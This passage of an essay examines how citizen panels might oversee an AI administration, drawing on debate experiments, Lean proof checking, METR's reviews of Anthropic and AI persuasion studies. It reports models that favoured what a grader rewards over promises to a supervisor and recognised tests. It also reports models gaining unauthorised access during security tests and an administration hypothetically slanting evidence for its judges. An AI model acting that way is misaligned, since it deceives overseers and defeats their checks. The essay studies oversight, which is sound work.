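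The theorem also requires jurors' errors to be independent. If all 501 jurors follow the same briefing, and it is right nine times in ten, the jury will also be right nine times in ten, and adding jurors won't make it more accurate.

A jury can be hardly more reliable than its briefing even if only a fifth of its members trust the briefing blindly. Suppose 100 of 501 jurors vote as the briefing recommends, while the other 401 judge for themselves and are each right 55 per cent of the time. When the briefing is wrong, 251 of those 401 must vote correctly for the jury to reach the right verdict, but on average only about 221 will. The chance of a correct majority is then roughly one in a thousand.

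### What trial jurors understand

The theorem does not establish whether *p* is above one-half when a case is complicated, but there is some older evidence from trial courts. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. The judges agreed with the juries 78 per cent of the time, and disagreed no more often in the cases they considered hard to understand. This suggests that confusion was not the main cause of the disagreements, although agreement with a judge does not show that a jury was right.

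Jurors seem to do worse with legal instructions. Cheryl Thomas, in *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), showed 797 English jurors the same simulated trial and found that only 31 per cent fully understood the judge's directions in the legal terms the judge had used. A written summary raised the share to 48 per cent. An oversight jury would need at least as much help with a rule about expected deaths per dose.

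Professional judges would share the jurors' other weaknesses. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists experiments in which both jurors and professional judges favoured evidence for what they already believed, ignored background rates, and thought an outcome more predictable once they knew it had happened. This last error, hindsight bias, is a particular danger in the vaccine case. Jurors who know that residents died in the ninth week will tend to think the administration should have foreseen the deaths. Because nearly all of them will lean the same way, their errors will not cancel out as Condorcet's theorem requires.

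### Experiments with debating AI systems

In a trial, each side can usually hire an expert as good as the other side's. A jury overseeing an AI administration could copy this by having one AI system argue against another. Researchers study this as a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that let weaker judges, human or machine, assess the work of stronger AI systems. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of contest in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

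Experiments on debate up to 2024 gave mixed results. Debate helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Two later experiments paid closer attention to what people believed beforehand, so they are more useful for thinking about juries.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true or false after one of two kinds of session. In one, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated, arguing for opposite answers. In the other, a single copy acted as adviser and argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Both lasted three rounds, during which the AI systems cited sources and the judges could ask questions.

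*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

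| Experiment | What the judges heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People improved after hearing two sides but not after hearing one. The averages for the single adviser also don't show how much damage it could do. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3 per cent of those judgments were still right at the end. If 501 independent jurors were each right with that probability, their majority would be right only about 38 per cent of the time, even though every juror had started with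 the right answer.

Carro and colleagues also had small groups discuss the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. A citizens' assembly talks for days and can request more evidence, so the result is only weak evidence against deliberation, but it does suggest that members should record a private vote before the discussion starts. Confident judges were also more accurate. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all judges.

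The 57.6 per cent is an average over many questions, so putting it into Condorcet's formula does not show that 501 such judges would be almost infallible. For example, 70 per cent of judges might be right on seven questions in ten, and only 29 per cent on the other three. A jury of 501 would then nearly always be right about the seven and wrong about the three, for an overall record of 70 per cent. Adding jurors would not improve that record, so the organisers would have to improve the debates on the hard questions.

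The same study showed that a shared error can survive a vote among AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave copies of one model a false belief and made them the majority of a panel. Enlarging the panel from three members to seven didn't help. In the seven-member panels, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6 per cent of the time. Panels that mixed different models and personas reversed the pattern: outvoted judges gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. A citizen panel that used AI advisers would therefore have good reason to take them from several developers.

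### How wide the gap was

None of this shows that people could judge a superhuman administration. Neither experiment measured how much more capable the AI debaters were than the human judges. Carro and colleagues compared models by their benchmark scores and assumed that the gap was widest for human judges. That gap was mostly in knowledge. Every question offered two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions were hard because they involved unfamiliar facts, not long chains of reasoning. A judge with a few hours and a good library could probably have looked up most of the answers. Opus 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's strongest model when Carro and colleagues' paper appeared.

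Studies of AI judges suggest what may happen as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), found that a judge's success in debates rose with its general ability. Engineers can improve that ability in an AI judge, but not in a person. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), add that debate did best of the four methods in that earlier work, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

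Training can also teach debaters to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), think this will happen unless the rules restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words per contribution stopped it in their experiments, but they also prevent a debater from explaining a subtle error properly. The Athenian water-clock involved the same trade-off. In the vaccine case, an advocate might need several pages to show that the administration's spoilage forecast rested on one faulty thermometer, but a dishonest advocate could use the same space to mislead.

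People may still contribute most where the AI is unsure. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the model was more accurate than human raters when its confidence was high, and less accurate when its confidence was low. An authority could therefore send panels the cases where the AI's confidence is low. But the administration would have to report its doubts honestly, and it would have a reason not to if doubtful cases went to a panel.

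### Checking a result without following it

A panel would not need to match the administration's reasoning if it could check the answer another way. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

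They could do this because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, an expert-maintained library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187 files and began a guide for human readers. The guide's 265-page draft of 22 November still took thirteen steps as given, so people were still working to understand the proof well after computers had finished checking it.

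Proof checkers also need to be checked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in these checkers during 2026, and that some people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to, but he still wrote a new checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean community used the checker on the Riemann proof.

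People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. This version is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines 290 mathematical results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. A reader who saw only that a computer had checked the code could easily believe that it had checked the theorem.

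### Which government decisions allow such a check

A government decision allows this kind of check if somebody can write the rule in exact terms and the decision follows from the rule and the data by calculation alone. This covers much of administration, including benefit payments, budgets, vote counts, the lottery that selects a panel, and access to records. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. An automated administration could similarly be required to prove that its software lets only independent inspectors alter a storage record.

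A computer could even confirm that a vaccine schedule saves as many lives as possible, without repeating the search that produced it. In a simple case, each dose prevents a fixed number of deaths, which varies by region, and each region can use a limited number of doses. The schedule is the best possible if it uses the whole supply and follows a cut-off in deaths prevented per dose, with every region above the cut-off getting all the doses it can use and every region below it getting none. Anyone with the figures can check this in one pass through the list of regions.

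The weakness of this check is that it depends on figures the administration supplies. In the earlier example, the delay complied with the rule only if more than a quarter of the doses would have spoiled. The delay therefore passes the check if the administration enters a spoilage rate of 40 per cent and fails if it enters 10 per cent. The calculation is correct in both cases, but the jury cannot learn from it which rate is true. The Riemann proof did not have this weakness, because a theorem about prime numbers does not depend on anybody's records.

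Many other decisions have no exact rule to check against. A panel might have to decide whether a quarantine was too harsh, or whether the administration should have expected a flood. The panel could require proof that the administration followed its own flood model, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model was reasonable.

### Judging by results

For such decisions, a panel might look at what happened afterwards. A patient with no knowledge of surgery can tell whether she can walk again. This idea fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. As Rost summarises it, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directions act better on the reasons they already have than they would otherwise. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record independently.

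Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI government, but sees two difficulties. An administration that runs everything changes the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict which measures its overseers will use and arrange to do well on those. Central banks raise the first difficulty too, but economists can at least compare one country's bank with another's.

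A world authority could create comparisons deliberately. Each year it might choose fifty regions at random and let a different planner, human or AI, handle their vaccines under the same rule. If the administration's own regions regularly had fewer deaths, a panel could give it credit without understanding its reasoning. This works for routine services with many cases to compare, but works badly for rare disasters. Even if an administration had handled forty emergencies without a catastrophe, its chance of catastrophe in each one could still be 7 per cent, because a system that dangerous would get through forty in a row about one time in twenty.

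Another reply is that panels can decide questions of value and leave technique to the administration, and the earlier division of tasks already gave them the choice of aims. This resembles checking a Lean proof, where people confirm that the formal statement says what they meant and the machine checks the proof. In both cases, people may approve a statement that looks right but is wrong. A panel may tell the administration to save the most lives, and the administration may then count lives from death certificates. It would then send fewer doses to places where officials record few deaths, although people there die just as often. To prevent this, the panel must know something about how the administration measures deaths, which is a matter of technique.

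Rost goes further, suggesting that a superintelligent administration might be the only party able to tell whether a measure still captures the value behind it. That may be true of some measures, but a local nurse could point out the fault with death certificates. Experiments offer little guidance here, because Rahman, Carro and their colleagues asked questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may behave differently.

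### An administration that learns to please its judges

A further weakness of a good track record is that an administration might earn it by doing what its judges reward rather than what they want. Developers train many AI systems with a grader, usually an automated one, that scores the systems' work, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares their intentions.

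The researchers told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model guided by its developers' wishes would follow the leaders' preference in both cases, while a reward-seeking model would follow the grader's.

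The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. In a set of coding tasks, later versions were also more likely to side with the grader. These versions were not released to the public, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough, because a model that predicts its grader correctly gets high marks, which leaves the training nothing to correct.

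A monitor that watches a system in use can count as a grader, and so can a citizen panel with the power to dismiss or retrain an administration. A reward-seeking administration would treat the region's residents well in the respects it expected the panel to examine. If panels cared about waiting times, it might send a first shipment early and let the second arrive late, or choose the explanation for a delay that members would find most sympathetic. Replacing the members every few weeks would give less protection than it seems to, because a fair lottery makes each panel of 500 resemble the population to within a few percentage points. An administration that had studied public opinion could therefore predict the next panel's reactions before the lottery took place.

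A panel could also order a test based on this experiment. Independent engineers would take two copies of the administrator and train one to believe that juries reward short waits and the other to believe that juries reward lives saved. They would then give both copies the same vaccine shortage and the same standing rule to save the most lives. An administrator that follows the rule for its own sake should produce nearly the same schedule both times. If the schedules differ widely, it is following what it believes juries reward. Jurors could compare the schedules without understanding how the system works.

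The engineers would need full access to the system, the right to retrain copies of it, and a way to keep the copies from recognising the test. Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs through training partly because models that only read about a grader's preferences can recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. A more capable administrator might also recognise that the beliefs were implanted, and its two schedules would then match whether or not it could be trusted.

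## Where the panel gets its information

Whatever method the five hundred citizens use to judge the vaccine delay, they need to know how many of the region's refrigerators worked. Most of the citizens live thousands of kilometres away and will never see the refrigerators. They will read a number in a file after several people and computer systems have handled it.

### From a refrigerator to a vote

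Suppose the region has 200 cold stores. Technicians inspect 120 of them, find broken refrigerators at 18, and enter the results in the administration's database. When the residents complain, a search program retrieves the records that seem relevant, and the administration's advocate picks some of them for the case file. Staff turn the file into a briefing and translate it. At the hearing, members ask an AI assistant to explain anything they did not understand, then discuss the case and vote.

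| Stage | How the fact can go missing or change |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Withheld: nobody visits the other 80 stores, so there is no record of their condition |
| Database | Slanted: the system counts a store that nobody visited as having no refrigerator |
| Search | Selected: the search covers the month of the inspection but not the repairs a month later |
| Case file | Selected: the advocate includes the 18 failures and leaves out the 102 stores that passed |
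| Briefing and translation | Slanted: "not confirmed" in one language becomes "absent" in another |
| Explanation | Slanted: the assistant describes spoilage at length and mentions repairs only if a member asks |
| Discussion | Withheld: an automatic summary drops a question about repairs that three members raised |

The administration could do almost all of this without lying. It could accurately report that 15 per cent of the stores it inspected had a broken refrigerator, or that 49 per cent of all stores had no confirmed working one, counting the 80 unvisited stores along with the 18 failures. On the earlier figures, the delay was proper only if more than a quarter of the doses would have spoiled. If the share of doses spoiled matches the share of stores without refrigeration, the 15 per cent figure supports the residents' case and the 49 per cent figure supports the administration's.

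Losses that look small at each stage also add up. If an unwelcome fact has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of the seven stages, it has only a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of influencing the vote.

Jurors find it hard to correct for selection because a record the administration chose looks just like one drawn at random. Suppose a juror starts with even odds that the administration acted properly, and a favourable record is twice as likely to turn up if it did. Five favourable records drawn at random would raise the odds to 32 to 1. But an administration with thousands of records could find five favourable ones however it had behaved, so five it picked itself should barely change the juror's odds.

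### Information capture

Regulators who rely on an industry for their facts tend to gradually adopt its views. This is called information capture, and it can happen without bribes or threats. A bank supervisor learns what a normal loss looks like from the banks, because nobody else has the figures. After some years, the supervisor sorts problems into the banks' categories and considers a reform impractical when the banks do.

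The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term in 2010 for a related problem, in which companies give a regulator more material than it can digest. Caputo describes how heavy the load can become even when nobody is trying to overwhelm the regulator. When the US government last revised its limit on fine particles in the air, changing that one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments. A panel that asked for everything on cold storage might receive forty million temperature readings. If the five hundred members split the readings equally and each read a thousand an hour, they would need 80 hours, and they would still have to work out what the readings meant.

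Jurors who serve for two weeks have little time to grow fond of the administration, but they arrive without a view of their own and may adopt the one in the case file. The permanent staff who prepare each jury are more likely to grow fond of the administration over time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies already control much of the evidence that outsiders need to judge them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger of catastrophe from the company's own models. The public received a redacted version, while METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, saw a fuller one.

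In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so the public could read all of it, though not the full report on which it relied.

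The next month's reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it presented a close call as a definite no. Drawing on the private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

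A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than they should. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

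METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, had stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore tell that far more is missing from the November assessment, though not what it is.

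METR depended on Anthropic's evidence but was hardly captured, since its conclusions were less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public wording. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) nevertheless expects little from such evaluators, because some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, the organisation is small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

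In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator therefore can't confirm a company's claim the way an accountant confirms a bank balance, and has to use judgment. Outsiders can assess that judgment only if they see the evidence.

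A world administration would have no commercial rivals, so it could not give Anthropic's reason for keeping evidence secret. But it could easily find another reason, such as the danger that saboteurs would use a map of the cold stores.

### How far conversation with AI shifts opinions

Complete records can still mislead a panel if whoever explains them wants a particular verdict. AI systems are good at this kind of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive of the developers' own models, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the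 immediate effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to give information and evidence shifted participants' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Conscientious panel members who kept asking for more facts could therefore be easier to mislead. Giving the models a participant's background and earlier views added less than one point, so hiding members' personal data from the administration would give them little protection against this kind of argument.

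Human advocates might be less persuasive than AI ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did, and by 5.6 points more than laypeople selected for their skill at persuasion. If an AI argued the administration's case and a local lawyer argued the residents', the administration would have an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

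AI persuasion can have much smaller effects outside the laboratory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their position. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The stealth persuasion had little effect largely because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 per cent of the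 stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

Velez and colleagues reasonably conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies, because nobody can force citizens to discuss politics with a chatbot. But panel members have agreed to spend days on one subject, and the organisers may give them an AI assistant to discuss it with. Their situation is therefore much more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of ordinary use.

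A shift half as large as the 21 points could reverse a verdict. Suppose 55 per cent of people would find against the administration after a fair hearing. By the jury theorem, a panel of 501 would almost certainly find against it too. If a slanted assistant persuaded ten people in every hundred to switch to the administration's side, the panel would almost certainly clear it.

This comparison is imperfect because a juror also hears the other side, and because opinions about basic income are different from findings about refrigerators. Attitudes may also be a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, such as signing a petition. Casting a ballot is an action, but it requires no sacrifice from a juror, so it is hard to predict whether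 AI would influence it the way it influences attitudes or the way it influences behaviour.

People sometimes act on an AI system's advice when a sponsor has paid for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 participants chose a book, and 61 per cent of those in the main persuasion condition picked a sponsored title, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. People may be more careful on a panel, since judging a government matters more to them than choosing a book.

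### AI that helps a group deliberate

Researchers have also used AI to help people find out what they agree on. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains that each participant writes an opinion, and the system drafts several statements for the whole group. The participants, who never talk to one another directly, rank the statements and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system revises it.

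A study of 5,734 people in Britain compared statements written by an AI mediator with those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, which included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The margin is modest, but an AI mediator can work with far more people than a human can. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, although participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

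The result is about which statement people liked, and people can like a statement that is wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. The objection has practical importance for an oversight jury, because if 480 members accept the administration's account and 20 have noticed that the repair records are missing, a statement that everybody can endorse will probably leave out the repairs. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an alternative version of common ground that records both what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which could give the jury a list of questions for the witnesses.

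The Habermas Machine has two parts, a model that writes statements and another that predicts how strongly people will endorse them. Hackenburg and colleagues used nearly the same design for persuasion. Their system produced at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to about nine. Whoever operated a panel's mediator could switch its goal from winning endorsement to changing minds without altering what the members see on screen. The members would need independent engineers to test which goal the mediator was optimizing for.

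Some distortions are unintentional. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold them into a general heading or drop them. Comments from the region in the vaccine case would be even rarer in a global consultation. Weinberg adds that if an AI tailors background material to each participant's education, people in the same discussion can end up with different facts. A panel could avoid this by giving everyone the same core file and letting the AI vary only the explanation.

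### Staff who answer to the panel

If the administration prepared the briefings, it would control most of the stages between the original evidence and the panel's vote. The obvious remedy is for panels to employ their own investigators. Frazier's council would rely partly on industry experts for its training materials, the kind of dependence that separate staff are meant to prevent.

Many of the experts who served ancient Athens were slaves owned by the city. In *Democracy's Slaves* (2017), the historian Paulin Ismard describes how public slaves kept archives, recorded payments and checked coins. They could stay and accumulate knowledge while the citizens in office usually changed every year. Under a law of 375/374 BCE, a public slave tested silver coins in the market and received fifty lashes if he failed to do so as the law required. Ismard argues that the Athenians gave such work to slaves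 so that no citizen could turn specialist knowledge into political power.

The arrangement was cruel, and nobody could defend copying it. The problem it addressed remains, because experts who serve panels for years will know far more than members who serve for weeks. A modern version would employ free people who have no vote on the verdict, and would move them regularly between departments so that they did not come to depend on one set of officials. It would be harder to control where they work afterwards. Under a world authority, an investigator's next employer might well be the administration, unless the law barred the move and investigators were paid enough to accept that restriction.

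Separate staff would still start with the administration's data. They could write a fairer briefing about the 120 inspected stores, but they would have to send somebody to the other 80 to learn anything about them.

### The power to demand records

A request from outside can lead an institution to search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling material for METR discovered transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

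Anthropic had strong reasons to find the missing transcripts in July but still overlooked them. Even an honest report that a search found nothing is therefore not proof that nothing exists, and a panel's own staff should run searches directly instead of sending the administration a list of questions. METR could not run its own searches. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models.

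Overseers also have to know what to ask for. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, its tests, how the agency monitors it and which version was running. With this dossier, the jury could learn that engineers had updated the spoilage forecast in the fourth week of the delay, and could demand the forecasts from before and after the update. Caputo would also require a new public process when an update in effect changes the rule the system applies.

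Some records will be dangerous to publish, and showing them to all 500 jurors would risk a leak. If each juror has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a document, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one will. The jury could draw twelve of its members by lot to read the secret material, which would reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. The twelve could then report, as METR could, whether the hidden material affects the verdict. The other 488 would have to trust their report, but the administration would not have chosen the twelve.

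No such power can produce a record that nobody made. Cold stores could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's temperature readings, as the registrars would for their population lists, so that any later change would show. But the fingerprint would not reveal that a reading was wrong when it was recorded, for example because the thermometer was hanging outside the refrigerator.

### Advisers from rival makers

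Panel members who rely on an AI assistant need some protection in case it is slanted. They could have two assistants from different developers, neither of which built the administrator. Members would then have a reasonable chance of noticing an error that one developer introduced in training. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, mixed panels of AI judges were better at correcting mistakes.

Rival developers would not be neutral, however, because dismissing the administrator would open up a very valuable contract. A competitor's assistant might therefore find fault with everything, so it would be more honest to treat it as an advocate and let the administrator's side reply. If the world had only one AI supplier, there would be no rivals to call on. Even with rivals, two assistants that read the same false storage file could agree and both be wrong.

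Organisers could also test the assistants during the hearing by assigning one to 250 members at random and the other to the remaining 250, then comparing the votes. If the assistants had no influence, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about nine percentage points. The test would almost certainly detect a difference as large as the 21 points in Velez's experiment, but it would detect a true difference of five points only about one time in five. It would miss a slant that both assistants shared, so members should also record a private vote before they first use an assistant.

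### Random audits

A panel that relies on complaints learns only of harms that somebody has noticed. A region may never learn that its doses could have come three weeks earlier. Random audits could find such cases, because every decision would have some chance of being reviewed, even if nobody had complained.

Panels could review only a tiny fraction of an automated administration's decisions. If the administration made a million decisions a day, twenty juries that each judged four cases a day would review 80 of them, or one in 12,500. They could still detect faults by sampling cases at random. If 1 per cent of decisions are faulty, 300 random cases have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty decision (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the twenty juries could judge 300 cases in four days.

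This assumes that jurors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only one in ten, their chance of finding a fault in 300 cases falls to 26 per cent. They would need to review about 3,000 cases, which would take more than five weeks, to get back to 95 per cent.

| Random cases reviewed | Jurors recognise every fault | Half of faults | One fault in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 55% | 33% | 8% |
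| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Better evidence would therefore help as much as more juries. If inspectors visited the cold stores in each sampled case, jurors might recognise half of the faults instead of a tenth, and a sample of 300 cases would have a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one fault. Jurors who only reread the administration's own file could check only whether it was internally consistent.

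Jurors would also raise false alarms. About 297 of the 300 decisions would be sound. If jurors wrongly condemned 2 per cent of those, they would raise about six false alarms, while recognising on average less than a third of one real fault. Each alarm would need a second hearing with fuller evidence before anyone acted on it, and after many false alarms the administration could easily dismiss a true one.

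A plain random sample also gives a late parcel the same chance of review as a late vaccine shipment. Suppose 500 of each day's million decisions each affect more than 100,000 people. If the juries spent half their time on these, they would review 40 a day, or 8 per cent. Somebody independent of the administration would have to draw every sample from a complete, numbered list, because a decision missing from the list cannot be drawn.

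Supervisors can also check everything at first and check less as evidence accumulates. For example, a regulator might let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample.

Physicians can judge an acne prescription at least as well as the system that wrote it, so they probably recognise most of its mistakes. But a system that made a mistake in 0.6 per cent of cases would still get through 500 cases without a fault about one time in twenty. That rate may be tolerable for acne cream, but across a million government decisions a day it would mean 6,000 mistakes. An administration that wanted less supervision would also have a reason to behave especially well early on. A panel that adopted the method should therefore keep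 the later samples unpredictable and, whenever a sample revealed a serious fault, go back to checking every decision of that kind.

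## Who sets the agenda and frames the question

Even with an honest file on every cold store, the five hundred citizens could reach a different verdict if the question changed. To answer "Did the delay break the rule to save the most lives?", they would have to compare numbers of deaths. They could answer "Did the administration act reasonably on the records it had?" with little such comparison, and a juror who is sure that the records were wrong could still say yes. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions a panel hears, in what order, and which options it chooses between.

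### Four powers of the organisers

The people who run a panel usually choose its topic, word the question, choose the witnesses and draft the options. Any one of these powers could determine the outcome of the vaccine case. An organiser who chose the topic could have the citizens spend their two weeks on a late shipment of school desks instead. An organiser who chose the witnesses could call six engineers to explain spoilage but no nurse from the region.

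Drafting the options is a less conspicuous way to influence the result. Suppose 40 per cent of the citizens want to clear the administration, 45 per cent want to order a correction, such as supplying portable refrigerators, and 15 per cent want to dismiss the administrator. If the ballot offers only clearance or dismissal, those who wanted a correction will probably vote to clear, because dismissing the world's administrator over one region seems excessive, and the administration will win by 85 to 15. If the ballot also offered a correction, that option would beat clearance by 60 to 40 and dismissal by 85 to 15 in head-to-head votes.

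### How the order of votes can pick the winner

Sometimes whoever controls the order of votes can determine the outcome. Suppose an assembly of 501 must decide whether scarce vaccine goes first to the oldest people (A), the people with the most years of life to lose (B) or health workers (C). The members form three groups of 167.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
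| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

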